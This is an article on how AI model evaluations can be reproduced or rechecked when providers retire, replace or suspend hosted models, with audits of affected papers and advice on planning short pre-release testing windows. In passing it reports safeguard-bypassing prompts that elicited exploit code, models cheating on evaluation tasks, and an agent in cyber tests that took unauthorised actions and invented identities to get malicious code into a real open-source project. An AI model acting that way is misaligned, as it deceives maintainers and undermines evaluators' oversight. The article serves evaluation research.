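# Reproducibility of evaluations of AI models whose access is time-limited or withdrawn

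## How an evaluated model becomes unavailable

An evaluation of an AI model tests what the model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it solves programming problems or how often it refuses dangerous requests. Many of the most capable language models are hosted, meaning that a company runs the model on servers it controls and outsiders can reach it only by sending text over the internet. *Language-Models-as-a-Service* (La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) examines how hosting affects reproducibility, which in machine learning means getting the same results from the same data and algorithm. Outside researchers can keep their data, but the provider holds the algorithm and can replace it or stop serving it, after which researchers cannot repeat the evaluation on the same model.

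### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a researcher tests how well a hosted model, M, adds up invoices. She writes 200 invoices, works out the totals herself, and sends each invoice to M once. M gets 130 right, a score of 65%. This study is much simpler than most real ones but has the same parts.

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are fixed by training and determine how the model responds to a given text. A researcher who uses a model through its provider's endpoint, the address where the provider serves it, never sees the weights. Each request she sends includes a model name, which may refer to a snapshot, meaning a fixed version, or be an alias for whichever version is newest. Similar names can work differently. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, which covers Claude models, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot,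 while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, and its weights stay the same for as long as the name exists. Anthropic can still change the software that routes requests, the safety classifiers that screen them and the sampling logic that picks each word, and such changes occasionally cause small differences in behaviour.

The researcher also chooses settings such as temperature, which controls how much chance affects each word the model produces. La Malfa and colleagues cite reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave varying answers even at temperature zero, where chance should play no part, so M might well score 127 tomorrow. Providers can also remove settings. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature as removed from the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026, and a script that sets it under that version gets an error.

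If M needs a calculator or has to process the invoices in stages, the researcher runs it inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. The remaining parts of the evaluation are the tasks (the 200 invoices) and the scorer, which here is a few lines of code that compare M's total with the correct one. In other studies, the scorer is a person or a second AI model, called a judge model, that grades the answers.

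The evaluation group METR worked with the same parts when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint (a checkpoint is the state of a model at one point in training). According to METR (2026), the group then ran the model on its own suite of software tasks, inside its own scaffold, and had to decide how to score the runs in which the model cheated. Evaluators can keep their tasks, scaffold and scoring code indefinitely, but the weights and the endpoint belong to the provider.

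### How access ends

A model is deprecated when its provider has announced its retirement but still offers access to it, and retired when that access ends. Withdrawal covers any loss of access, whether planned or sudden, permanent or temporary.

An early case involved Codex, a variant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned for writing code and offered as a free beta for more than a year. On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI gave notice that it would shut Codex down that Thursday. About a hundred academic papers had used the model. Willison, in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, thought the three days' notice would shake confidence in OpenAI as a platform to build on. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, a commentary from the same week, reports that OpenAI responded to the criticism by letting researchers apply through a form for continued access, for an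 unspecified period. Some access seems to have lasted into the winter, since OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists the main Codex model a second time with a shutdown date of 4 January 2024.

The same commentary objected that OpenAI maintained snapshots of its newer models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for only three months each, which left almost no prospect of reproducible research on them. This was too pessimistic for at least one snapshot, gpt-4-0314, whose shutdown OpenAI eventually set for 26 March 2026, three years after the date in its name. However, OpenAI restricted that snapshot to existing users from 10 January 2024, so researchers who had already used it could have rerun their study in 2025, but a sceptic who had never used it could not.

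Scheduled retirement now follows published rules. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require faster retirement. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. On 30 September 2026 it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on 30 November, fourteen months after the date of the snapshot. Requests to the model through Anthropic's own interface now fail. Amazon's Bedrock service and the Google-managed version set their own retirement dates, so a model retired in one place may still be available in another. Retirement also does not always end access. Claude Opus 3 is formally retired, but Anthropic still offers it to paying subscribers and, on request, to developers.

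Models labelled "preview" can be withdrawn at shorter notice. OpenAI warns that it may retire a preview with as little as two weeks' notice. Google promised the same minimum for its previews, but a user on its developer forum pointed out, in the thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, that it had given only eleven days' notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The deprecation notice came on 26 February 2026, and the shutdown was planned for 9 March. A preview is often the first version of a new model that outsiders can test, so early findings tend to concern the versions with the shortest notice.

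Some evaluators get access even earlier, during a window before release. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested two checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. When such a window closes, the company has no retirement to announce, because the checkpoint was never public. The model it eventually releases may be a later checkpoint.

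A provider can also replace a model while still accepting requests under its old name. In January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* notes that the company announced this publicly, but a script that was already running would have kept collecting answers, now from the new model, without any change to its requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), by Chauvin and three co-authors, describes a way to detect unannounced changes. The method requests a single token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and tracks the average probability the model assigned to it, which is enough to reveal one step of further training. Using this and a related method, Chauvin's group found several changes that providers had not disclosed.

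### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

None of the notice periods would have helped an evaluator of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, which shares the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, while its other models remained available.

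The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic disputed that this justified a recall. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that older and weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities. This is Anthropic's side of the dispute. Anthropic also says the directive gave no specific details of the national security concern.

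On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored that model to users worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also reported the model's return. Subscribers on most paid plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July and had to buy credits after that. Access through the big cloud platforms was to follow as quickly as possible.

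The restored system differed slightly from the withdrawn one because Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but, according to Anthropic, also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Someone who ran a coding test on 10 June and repeated it on 2 July would have used the same model name and, if Anthropic kept its general promise about names, the same weights. Even so, the classifier alone could account for a lower score on the repeat test.

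Governments may intervene like this again. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* reports that on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners because the government had asked for a staggered release.

### Three ways of checking a result

If a reader doubts the 65% figure in the invoice example, her options for checking it depend on what still exists.

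She can recheck the result by recomputing the score from M's saved answers, without sending M anything. Suppose she finds that the scoring code rejected eight correct totals because M had written them with a comma, as in 1,200. The score would then rise to 138 out of 200, or 69%.

Corrections of this kind can be very large. METR reports its results as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model is predicted to succeed with a given reliability. From the same runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR calculated a time horizon at 50% reliability of about 11 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement, but a reader with the recorded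 runs could apply any of these rules, or a different one, years after the model becomes unavailable.

Re-execution means running the same test again on the same model, in this case giving M the same 200 invoices with the original settings and scaffold. If M now gets 127 right, the first score was probably not a fluke. If it gets 60, either something is wrong with the original record or the endpoint is no longer serving the same system. Saved answers cannot show whether M would score similarly again, because they record only one run.

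The reader can also attempt replication by sending the invoices to a newer model, N. If N gets 182 right, or 91%, that neither confirms nor refutes the score for M. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, the 2023 commentary on Codex, argues that when a newer model fails to reproduce a paper's result, nobody can tell whether the models differ or the paper was flawed. But if the original claim was broader, for example that language models make more mistakes on longer invoices, running N is a fair test of it, and a better one than running M again.

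| Check | What it needs | Endpoint closed, provider keeps the weights | Weights lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck from records | M's saved answers, the correct totals, the scorer | Possible | Possible |
| Re-execution | M itself, the invoices, the settings, the scaffold, the scorer | Only for the provider and those it admits | Impossible |
| Replication on another model | The invoices, the scaffold, the scorer, any other model | Possible | Possible |

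A recheck is possible only if somebody kept the materials. If the researcher published only the figure of 65% and deleted the answers, rechecking it became impossible even before the endpoint shut down. The scorer can also become unavailable. If she had used a hosted judge model, its provider could retire it just as M's provider retired M, and the reader would have to grade the answers by hand or with a different judge. Evaluation software can be withdrawn too. OpenAI, for example, scheduled the shutdown of its evaluation dashboard and graders for 30 November 2026.

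Evaluations are easier to rerun when the developer has published the weights, because anyone who downloaded a copy can keep running the model. Together AI's redirect did not affect researchers who had Mistral-7B on their own machines. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that once a provider stops serving a closed model, trust in an old experiment depends on the historical data and on how far the research community agrees that the testing method is reliable. Their example is a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI removed on 11 May 2023.

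Even a result that passes every check may be of little use to someone choosing a model today. The 65% figure can remain correct for M indefinitely, but a firm deciding whether to let N handle its invoices learns almost nothing from it.

This has already caused confusion over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR evaluated an early version during a limited window in March 2026 and put its 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. On 7 April Anthropic gave selected partners a later version. Some commentators then argued that Mythos Preview was hardly better at cyberattack tasks than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traced part of the disagreement to the two versions. Several benchmark scores came from an early checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5. The April version was much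 stronger, about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch's index of cyber benchmarks, compared with two or three months for GPT-5.5. Epoch allows that the sceptics were not necessarily wrong. Their figures were accurate for the early checkpoint, but Anthropic's partners were using the later version.

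## How much published research uses retired models

Natural language processing, the study of software that handles human language, relies heavily on hosted models. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) measured how many of the field's papers depend on models that providers have since withdrawn. They collected 74,029 papers, dated 2018 to 2026, from the ACL Anthology, the field's open archive. An AI model read each paper and listed every model the authors had run, leaving out those they only cited. The team looked up each model's dates on the providers' pages. A second AI model agreed with 96.7% of the extractions, and a manual check of 100 papers found about 95% of the listed models correct.

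In total, 20,575 papers used at least one closed model (one whose weights are not public) from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. That is 28% of the whole collection but 48% of the papers published since 2023. OpenAI models appear in 95% of the 20,575.

### Deprecated models and models already shut down

As of the audit on 24 June 2026, providers had announced the retirement of at least one model version used in 14,723 of the 20,575 papers (71.6%), though many of those versions were still available. Providers had already shut down at least one version used in 7,067 papers (34.3%), and only these papers' experiments could no longer be fully re-run.

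A paper that compared ten models counts as affected if one of them is gone. For only 1,348 of the 20,575 papers (6.6%), providers had shut down every closed model used. Some of those papers also tested open-weight models, and those tests can still be rerun.

The number of papers that used a deprecated model nearly tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026, which Dong and colleagues describe as an accelerating trend. Much of the increase probably comes from a single announcement. On 22 April 2026, OpenAI emailed users a deprecation notice for a batch of older models. The email, reposted by a user in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, lists eleven of them for shutdown on 23 October. The eleven include the remaining standard snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, two of the most used models in the archive. Thousands of papers came to depend on a deprecated model that day, but researchers could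 still rerun them because the models had not yet been shut down.

The figures also depend on how precisely authors named their models. Of 56,359 mentions of closed models, only 14% gave an exact snapshot. Another 58% gave a name such as "GPT-4", which was enough to match the model to a family with known dates. The remaining 28% could not be dated, often because the authors had written only "ChatGPT". Dong and colleagues want a reporting checklist so that more papers give the exact snapshot.

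Dong and colleagues call their results a lower bound because the total includes 2,746 papers with no datable model, which cannot be counted as affected. Excluding these papers raises the share with a deprecated model from 71.6% to 83%, and the share with a shut-down model from 34.3% to 40%. Family names add another error, which could make the shares too high or too low. The audit assumes that providers usually close a whole family at once, but OpenAI shut down gpt-4-0314 in March 2026 and gpt-4-0613 seven months later. A 2023 paper that lists its model only as "GPT-4" could have used either.

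### Papers that appear after the model has gone

Some papers depend on a model that has already been retired when they are published. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, looked for such papers in medicine and biology. They searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, for articles published from January 2022 to March 2026, and used GPT-4o to identify the models that each of 61,077 abstracts described using. They limited the analysis to the 50 most common models, which left 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers, counting each model once per paper.

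In 3,715 mentions (41.6%), the model's retirement date fell within two years of the paper's publication. In 256 mentions (2.9%), the model had already been retired when the paper appeared. Among models with a retirement date, the average gap between publication and retirement was about 18 months.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 shows how publication delay produces these figures. Anthropic released it in June 2024 and retired it about 16 months later, on 28 October 2025. If a hospital team needs a year after its last experiment for writing, peer review and revision, it can publish while the model is still available only if it finishes its experiments in the model's first four months. Of the 172 papers that named Claude Sonnet 3.5, 57 (33%) came out after it was retired. Anthropic announced the retirement eleven weeks ahead, on 13 August 2025, when many of those papers were probably already with a journal.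 If a reviewer asked for another run in November, researchers could no longer do it on the same model. The search stopped five months after the retirement, so the number of late papers is probably higher than 57.

The overall figure of 2.9% is low partly because OpenAI was still serving GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the two most popular older models, when the search ended. They make up over 40% of the mentions, and no paper in the sample could have appeared after their retirement. Among mentions of models that had been retired by the time of the analysis, 28.5% came from papers published after the model's retirement.

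Wolfrath and colleagues looked only at abstracts, but papers often give the exact model version in the main text. They also excluded general names such as "Claude" and "ChatGPT", so their percentages describe only papers whose abstracts name a recognisable model. Human reviewers checked 50 extractions and found 96.2% accuracy. Most of the errors were models that GPT-4o had missed.

### Retirements since the audits

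Both audits used information from the summer of 2026, and several large retirements have happened since. Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, reported that OpenAI had shut down gpt-4-0613, gpt-4-turbo and o1 on 23 October. The *openai api models* page on endoflife.date, a lifecycle tracker, gives the same date for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table tracks the main models in the biomedical audit.

| Model | Papers in the audit | Retirement date in the audit | Position in early December 2026 |
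|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,466 | 23 October 2026 | Retired on that date |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,256 | 23 October 2026 | Retired on that date |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 102 | 23 October 2026 | Retired on that date |
| o1 | 96 | 23 October 2026 | Retired on that date |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 | 20 October 2026 | Outlasted that date; redirect announced for 1 December |
| GPT-5 | 170 | 11 December 2026 | Deprecated, date unchanged |
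| GPT-4o | 1,302 | None | Deprecated, shutdown due 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4o mini | 124 | None | Deprecated, shutdown due 14 January 2027 |

The four models that OpenAI retired on 23 October account for about 3,900 of the 8,931 mentions, so their retirement raised retired models' share of mentions from 10% in July to roughly 54%. The 41.6% figure is also out of date. OpenAI announced the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 14 October, so every paper on them published after mid-January 2025 now falls within the two-year limit. Adding those papers could raise the share to as much as 58%.

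The 34.3% figure for the language-processing archive must also have risen, since 6,513 of its papers used GPT-4. The published totals aren't enough to calculate the exact new figure because many papers used several models, but anyone can redo the count with the data Dong and colleagues have released.

The two audits give different retirement dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16 and 20 October, but Google was still serving the model in November. According to Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026), Google then announced that from 1 December it would send requests for the model to Gemini 3.8 Flash, much as Together AI had done with Mistral-7B. Dates can also differ between platforms run by the same company. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a user found that one Google service listed that model for retirement on 20 October while another had announced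 no date.

OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity on a model after its shutdown date, but most people who want to check a paper have no such arrangement.

### Missing files and faulty code

Retirement is only one reason a study cannot be rerun. For *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (2025), Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues tried to repeat published experiments to find out which problems occur in practice. They reviewed 85 papers from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 35 came with no code or data and another 15 had files too incomplete to recover, so 50 of the 85 could not be rerun even if the model was still available.

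The team limited its attempts to the 69 papers that used OpenAI models. Eighteen of these seemed to have usable files, but only five could be run.

Only three of the 13 failures involved models that were no longer available, and each of these also had another recorded problem. Two had faulty code, and the third needed an outdated external interface. The other ten had only ordinary software problems, such as missing scripts, unspecified library versions, broken code or poor instructions.

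Model retirement caused more serious problems for two of the five studies that ran. Ahmed and colleagues had used Codex for most of their work on summarising code, but OpenAI had since shut it down, so Angermeir and colleagues could repeat only the part that used GPT-3.5 Turbo. Siddiq and colleagues had tested how well models write regular expressions (patterns for searching text), and one of their models, text-davinci-003, was also no longer available.

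For each of the five studies, the team chose the experiments it could afford to repeat, ran each one 15 to 30 times, and calculated the range that should contain 95% of results. It treated an original score as reproducible if it fell inside that range. No study passed completely, but two passed in part. About two-thirds of the scores were reproducible in a vulnerability detection study by Zhou and colleagues, as were 25 of 32 in a log analysis study by Xiao and colleagues. The other three studies mostly failed, including the regular expression study, where only five of 26 scores were reproducible.

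Later papers sometimes misstate this result. Dong and colleagues, for example, write that none of 85 studies relying on OpenAI models could be fully reproduced. The review covered 85 papers, but not all of them used OpenAI models, and the finding that none could be fully reproduced is based on five papers.

Angermeir and colleagues' sample was small and not random. From one of the two conferences, they took only papers with a badge for sharing their materials, which should have favoured well-documented work. They ran their tests about a year after the papers appeared, when OpenAI still offered gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, the snapshots they used for at least four of the five studies. OpenAI withdrew both on 23 October 2026, so most outsiders can no longer repeat the reproductions. As papers age, model retirements will prevent the reproduction of more studies whose files are complete.

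### Whether the affected findings were wrong

A paper can depend on a retired model and still be correct. Dong and colleagues state that they examined only whether experiments can be re-executed, and they did not record what each model was used for. Losing access to GPT-4 affects a paper about GPT-4's own behaviour more than one that used it as one of several baselines. Wolfrath and colleagues compared publication dates with retirement dates, which does not test whether results are correct. Neither audit checked whether researchers had saved their outputs, and some of the affected papers can probably still be rechecked from such records.

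Angermeir and colleagues compared old scores with new ones, but even a large difference is hard to interpret. Pan and colleagues had reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of programs correctly from Python into other programming languages. In 15 new runs, the success rate never rose above 56%, and chance variation between runs cannot explain so large a gap. However, Pan and colleagues did not say which version of GPT-4 they had used, so Angermeir's team chose gpt-4-0613. The team also had to rebuild the software environment for running the translated programs. The original score may have been wrong, or it may have been right for gpt-4-0314. OpenAI has now shut down both versions.

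## Planning an evaluation for a short access window

An evaluator who has a model for only a week cannot fix mistakes after access ends, so she has to plan time to fix them before then. METR's account of its own process gives an idea of how much. METR runs a model six times on each task in its software suite, about 1,000 runs in all, which in theory takes about a day. In practice, the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. If that means five to ten working days, the runs need only a tenth to a fifth of the time.

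Most of the remaining time goes on staff work and restarts. METR first sets up access and, if the model is unreleased, debugs new behaviour in the model's programming interface. It then tries scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks. During the main runs, the infrastructure often breaks, or a task needs fixing, and METR has to restart some runs. Afterwards it uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs where the model may have cheated, and several people review the flagged runs. It also checks whether the token budget, which limits how much text the model can process in a run, was large enough.

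### How long evaluators have had

Many evaluators have had less time than this. Most of the figures below come from miclchen's list of published access windows. Claude Opus 4.6 compiled the list from evaluators' reports and system cards (safety reports that developers publish with their models), and miclchen spot-checked it. The GPT-6 Astra entry comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The evaluators include two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage.

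| Model and release date | Evaluator | Access | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | From 3 September | Ended 9 September, after six days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Seven days | Not stated |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | From 10 July | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | CAISI | One week | At least two to three days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | AISI | Three working days | Not stated |
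| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo | From 24 January | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Not stated | 2 to 9 April |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Apollo | High-throughput access for two days | Three days |

The time between first access and release can be much longer than the time spent testing. CAISI had Claude Opus 4.5 for a week, but the only testing time on record is "at least 2–3 days" of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release and has indicated that it spent less time than that on testing. Developers and evaluators can also report different lengths for the same period. OpenAI reported that METR worked on o3 and o4-mini for 15 days, while METR reported three weeks, and the two figures agree if OpenAI counted working days.

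An access window can also end too late for the results to affect the release. METR received its checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the model, so its seven days of access lasted until the release.

The dates and durations of many access windows are never published, so the windows in the table may not be typical. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports external testing by METR, but its overview of that testing gives no dates or durations. AISI had no window for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let the institute test the model before release.

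### The 20-day norm

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes an evaluation period of at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, a standard for external evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, describes four weeks as "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems".

Both wordings, as miclchen quotes them, allow exceptions. Under the Code, a developer could argue that a particular risk or method needs less time, and AEF-1's figure does not cover a small update to a familiar model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) says at one point that the Code "requires" 20 days for most evaluations, which is stronger than the quoted text, but elsewhere uses the Code's own word, "appropriate".

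GPT-5 comes closest to the norm. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 business days before release. Its evaluation took three of those four weeks, and it is unclear whether its access lasted until release. SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 covered six weekdays, and Apollo's test of GPT-6 Astra lasted three days.

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can use existing tests and basic prompting but usually have no time to design new methods, build a scaffold for the model or rerun failed tests. But a longer window requires the developer to assign staff to it and may delay the release, and a checkpoint handed over four weeks early may differ more from the released model.

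### Settling the terms

The first step is to agree the terms of access, because they limit what the evaluator can measure and publish. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells her about it, and how long she has.

With black-box access, an evaluator can send requests and read the answers, and sometimes also the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigned to each word, and lets the evaluator train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives full access to the internals. Charnock and colleagues combine these types of access with increasing amounts of information from the developer to define three levels. Their summary table lists a minimum of 20 business days even for the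 lowest level, black-box access with minimal information. This is inconsistent with their text, which describes evaluators at that level as having too little time to repeat tests or design new ones.

An evaluator with only five days should probably ask for word probabilities before more documents. Probabilities make estimates less noisy, so she needs fewer runs, and Charnock and colleagues expect she would have no time to use much extra information. A version of the model without safety refusals also helps, because a refusal can hide an ability. OpenAI gave METR such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold.

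The evaluator may need the same access to an older model for comparison. Apollo measured how often GPT-6 Astra mentioned in its chain of thought that it might be in a test. Apollo had to compare the result with GPT-5.5 because it had no access to the chain of thought of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol.

**Data retention.** A private test is useful only while developers have not seen its questions, since a model trained on them could score well without having the ability being tested. METR therefore requires zero data retention for its private tasks, so the provider stores neither prompts nor answers. Anthropic's terms for Claude Fable 5 ruled this out by requiring all users to let the company keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, declined to run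 its verified evaluation for this reason. The foundation offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over its private questions.

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after release, so even a quick compromise might have come too late. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic planned the same 30-day retention for future models that were at least as capable. An evaluator who expects such terms could write a separate set of questions in advance and accept that she can use them only once.

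**Containment.** If the model can run code or use the internet, the evaluator and the developer need to agree in advance what it may access and who will stop it if it goes further. Ticong describes cyber tests in which AISI deliberately turned on internet access and switched off the provider's safeguards. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of those actions involved Claude Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations, which shows that one incident can cause other evaluators to lose access.

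**Confidentiality and review.** Developers often share information they do not want published. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential material, and it says the review did not lead it to change any conclusions or its tone. METR could publish anything based only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

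METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 had carried a similar note, which added that no other report on METR's website had needed such approval. METR's account is good evidence that OpenAI did not alter the GPT-5.6 Sol findings, but an informal understanding gives little protection to an evaluator with more damaging findings. A written agreement could limit the review to confidential material, set a deadline and let the evaluator disclose that the developer had removed something. It should also let the evaluator keep the transcripts, the full records of each run, for later rechecks.

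### Preparing before the window opens

Before access begins, the evaluator should finish everything that does not need the new model. She can build the whole pipeline, including the tasks, scaffold, scorer and logging, and run it from start to finish on a model that is already available. METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines recommend such a trial on a reference model, to check that the model scores roughly as expected.

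The guidelines list several faults that a trial can expose, such as a scaffold that cuts off part of the instructions or a scorer that rejects correct answers. Other faults appear only on the new model's endpoint. If requests queue, for example, an agent can stall halfway through a task until whatever it was working on has expired.

METR suggested GPT-4 as the reference model, but OpenAI has since retired it, so an open-weight model is a safer choice. If the evaluator uses a hosted model, she should check that its retirement date falls well after the window.

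Next, she writes down the main questions in order of importance, so that the team knows what to drop if it loses a day. She also writes rules for which runs to repeat, exclude or count as failures. Without these rules, the team will make those choices after seeing the scores, and those choices can affect the results as much as they did in METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR's guidelines sort failures into three groups. In the invoice example, if M gives no answer because its calculator crashed, the failure is spurious. It is not evidence about M's ability, and the evaluator should fix the calculator and repeat the run. If M has a working calculator but misunderstands how a discount applies, the failure is real and should count. The third group is tradeoffs. M might check every line so carefully that it runs out of its token budget. Telling it to hurry would fix that invoice but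 might cause errors on others. Before the main runs begin, the evaluator should decide whether to correct such failures whenever they appear or to try to fix them on practice tasks and accept those that remain.

METR also warns in the guidelines that a significant fall in score after the evaluator excludes or repeats runs is evidence of gaming. METR was thinking of dangerous abilities, where a developer benefits from a low score. When a high score helps to sell a model, unexplained increases deserve the same suspicion. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation using them. Its current process still follows the same basic order, with practice tasks first and then a separate main set.

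### Working through the window

On the first day, the evaluator checks that the endpoint returns everything the developer promised. A few long runs are worth including in this check because some faults are worse on long tasks. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing on long simulated cyberattack tasks.

She then elicits the model on a development set, a small group of practice tasks that do not count towards the result. METR's guidelines tell evaluators to fix every spurious failure there and work on the main causes of the others. They can stop once they have dealt with all the major causes, or the five most important if new kinds of failure keep appearing. The development tasks must be separate from the main set, because a prompt tuned to particular tasks may not help with others. A much higher score on the development set than on the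 main set is a sign of this.

The main set can then run largely without staff, and even a short window may allow a very large number of runs. Apollo put GPT-6 Astra through 10,000 ordinary runs and 20,000 control runs in a simulated research task within its three days of testing. The number of runs is often not the main limit on a short evaluation. How best to divide them between new tasks and repeats is a statistical question.

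Reading the transcripts takes longer. In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to read every run in the main set that scored below the maximum and to describe why the model failed. Successful runs also need checking, since the model may have cheated. The team should start reading while the main set is still running, because it can repeat a spoiled run only while it has access to the model.

Evaluators should leave the last part of the window free to repeat runs that crashed and any that may need repeating because the developer has changed the system. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes what can happen without this spare time. OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks (prompts that get around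 the safeguards). AISI could not properly test that final version, so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the fix worked.

### A five-day and a twenty-day schedule

Suppose a team wants to know how well M handles software tasks. The team has 20 development tasks and 120 main tasks, and plans to run M six times on each main task, for 720 runs. If M fails half of them, two reviewers who can each read 40 transcripts a day will need four and a half days to read all 360 failures.

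| Stage | Five working days | Twenty working days |
|---|---|---|
| Check access and logging | Day 1 | Days 1–2 |
| Elicit on the development set | Day 2, one existing scaffold | Days 3–7, three scaffolds |
| Run the main set | Day 3 | Days 8–9 |
| Read transcripts | Day 4, 80 failures | Days 10–14, all 360 failures and 40 suspicious successes |
| Repeat spoiled runs | Day 5 | Days 15–17 |
| Design and run a follow-up test | None | Days 18–20 |

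The five-day team keeps all 720 runs, because cutting them would save little staff time. It gives up the follow-up test, most of the elicitation and most of the reading during the window. It can read the other 280 failures after access ends, which takes another three and a half days. If it then finds that one task had a missing file, it can exclude the six affected runs but cannot repeat them.

The shorter schedule is enough to support a claim such as "M completed half of these runs with this scaffold". It does not show that M can do no better, because a low score may reflect poor elicitation, and another scaffold might have raised it. This is a serious gap if the team is testing for a dangerous ability. The twenty-day team can report that it tried three scaffolds and worked on the main causes of failure. A low score from that team is better evidence that M lacks the ability than one from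 the shorter schedule, but it still does not set an upper limit on what M can do.

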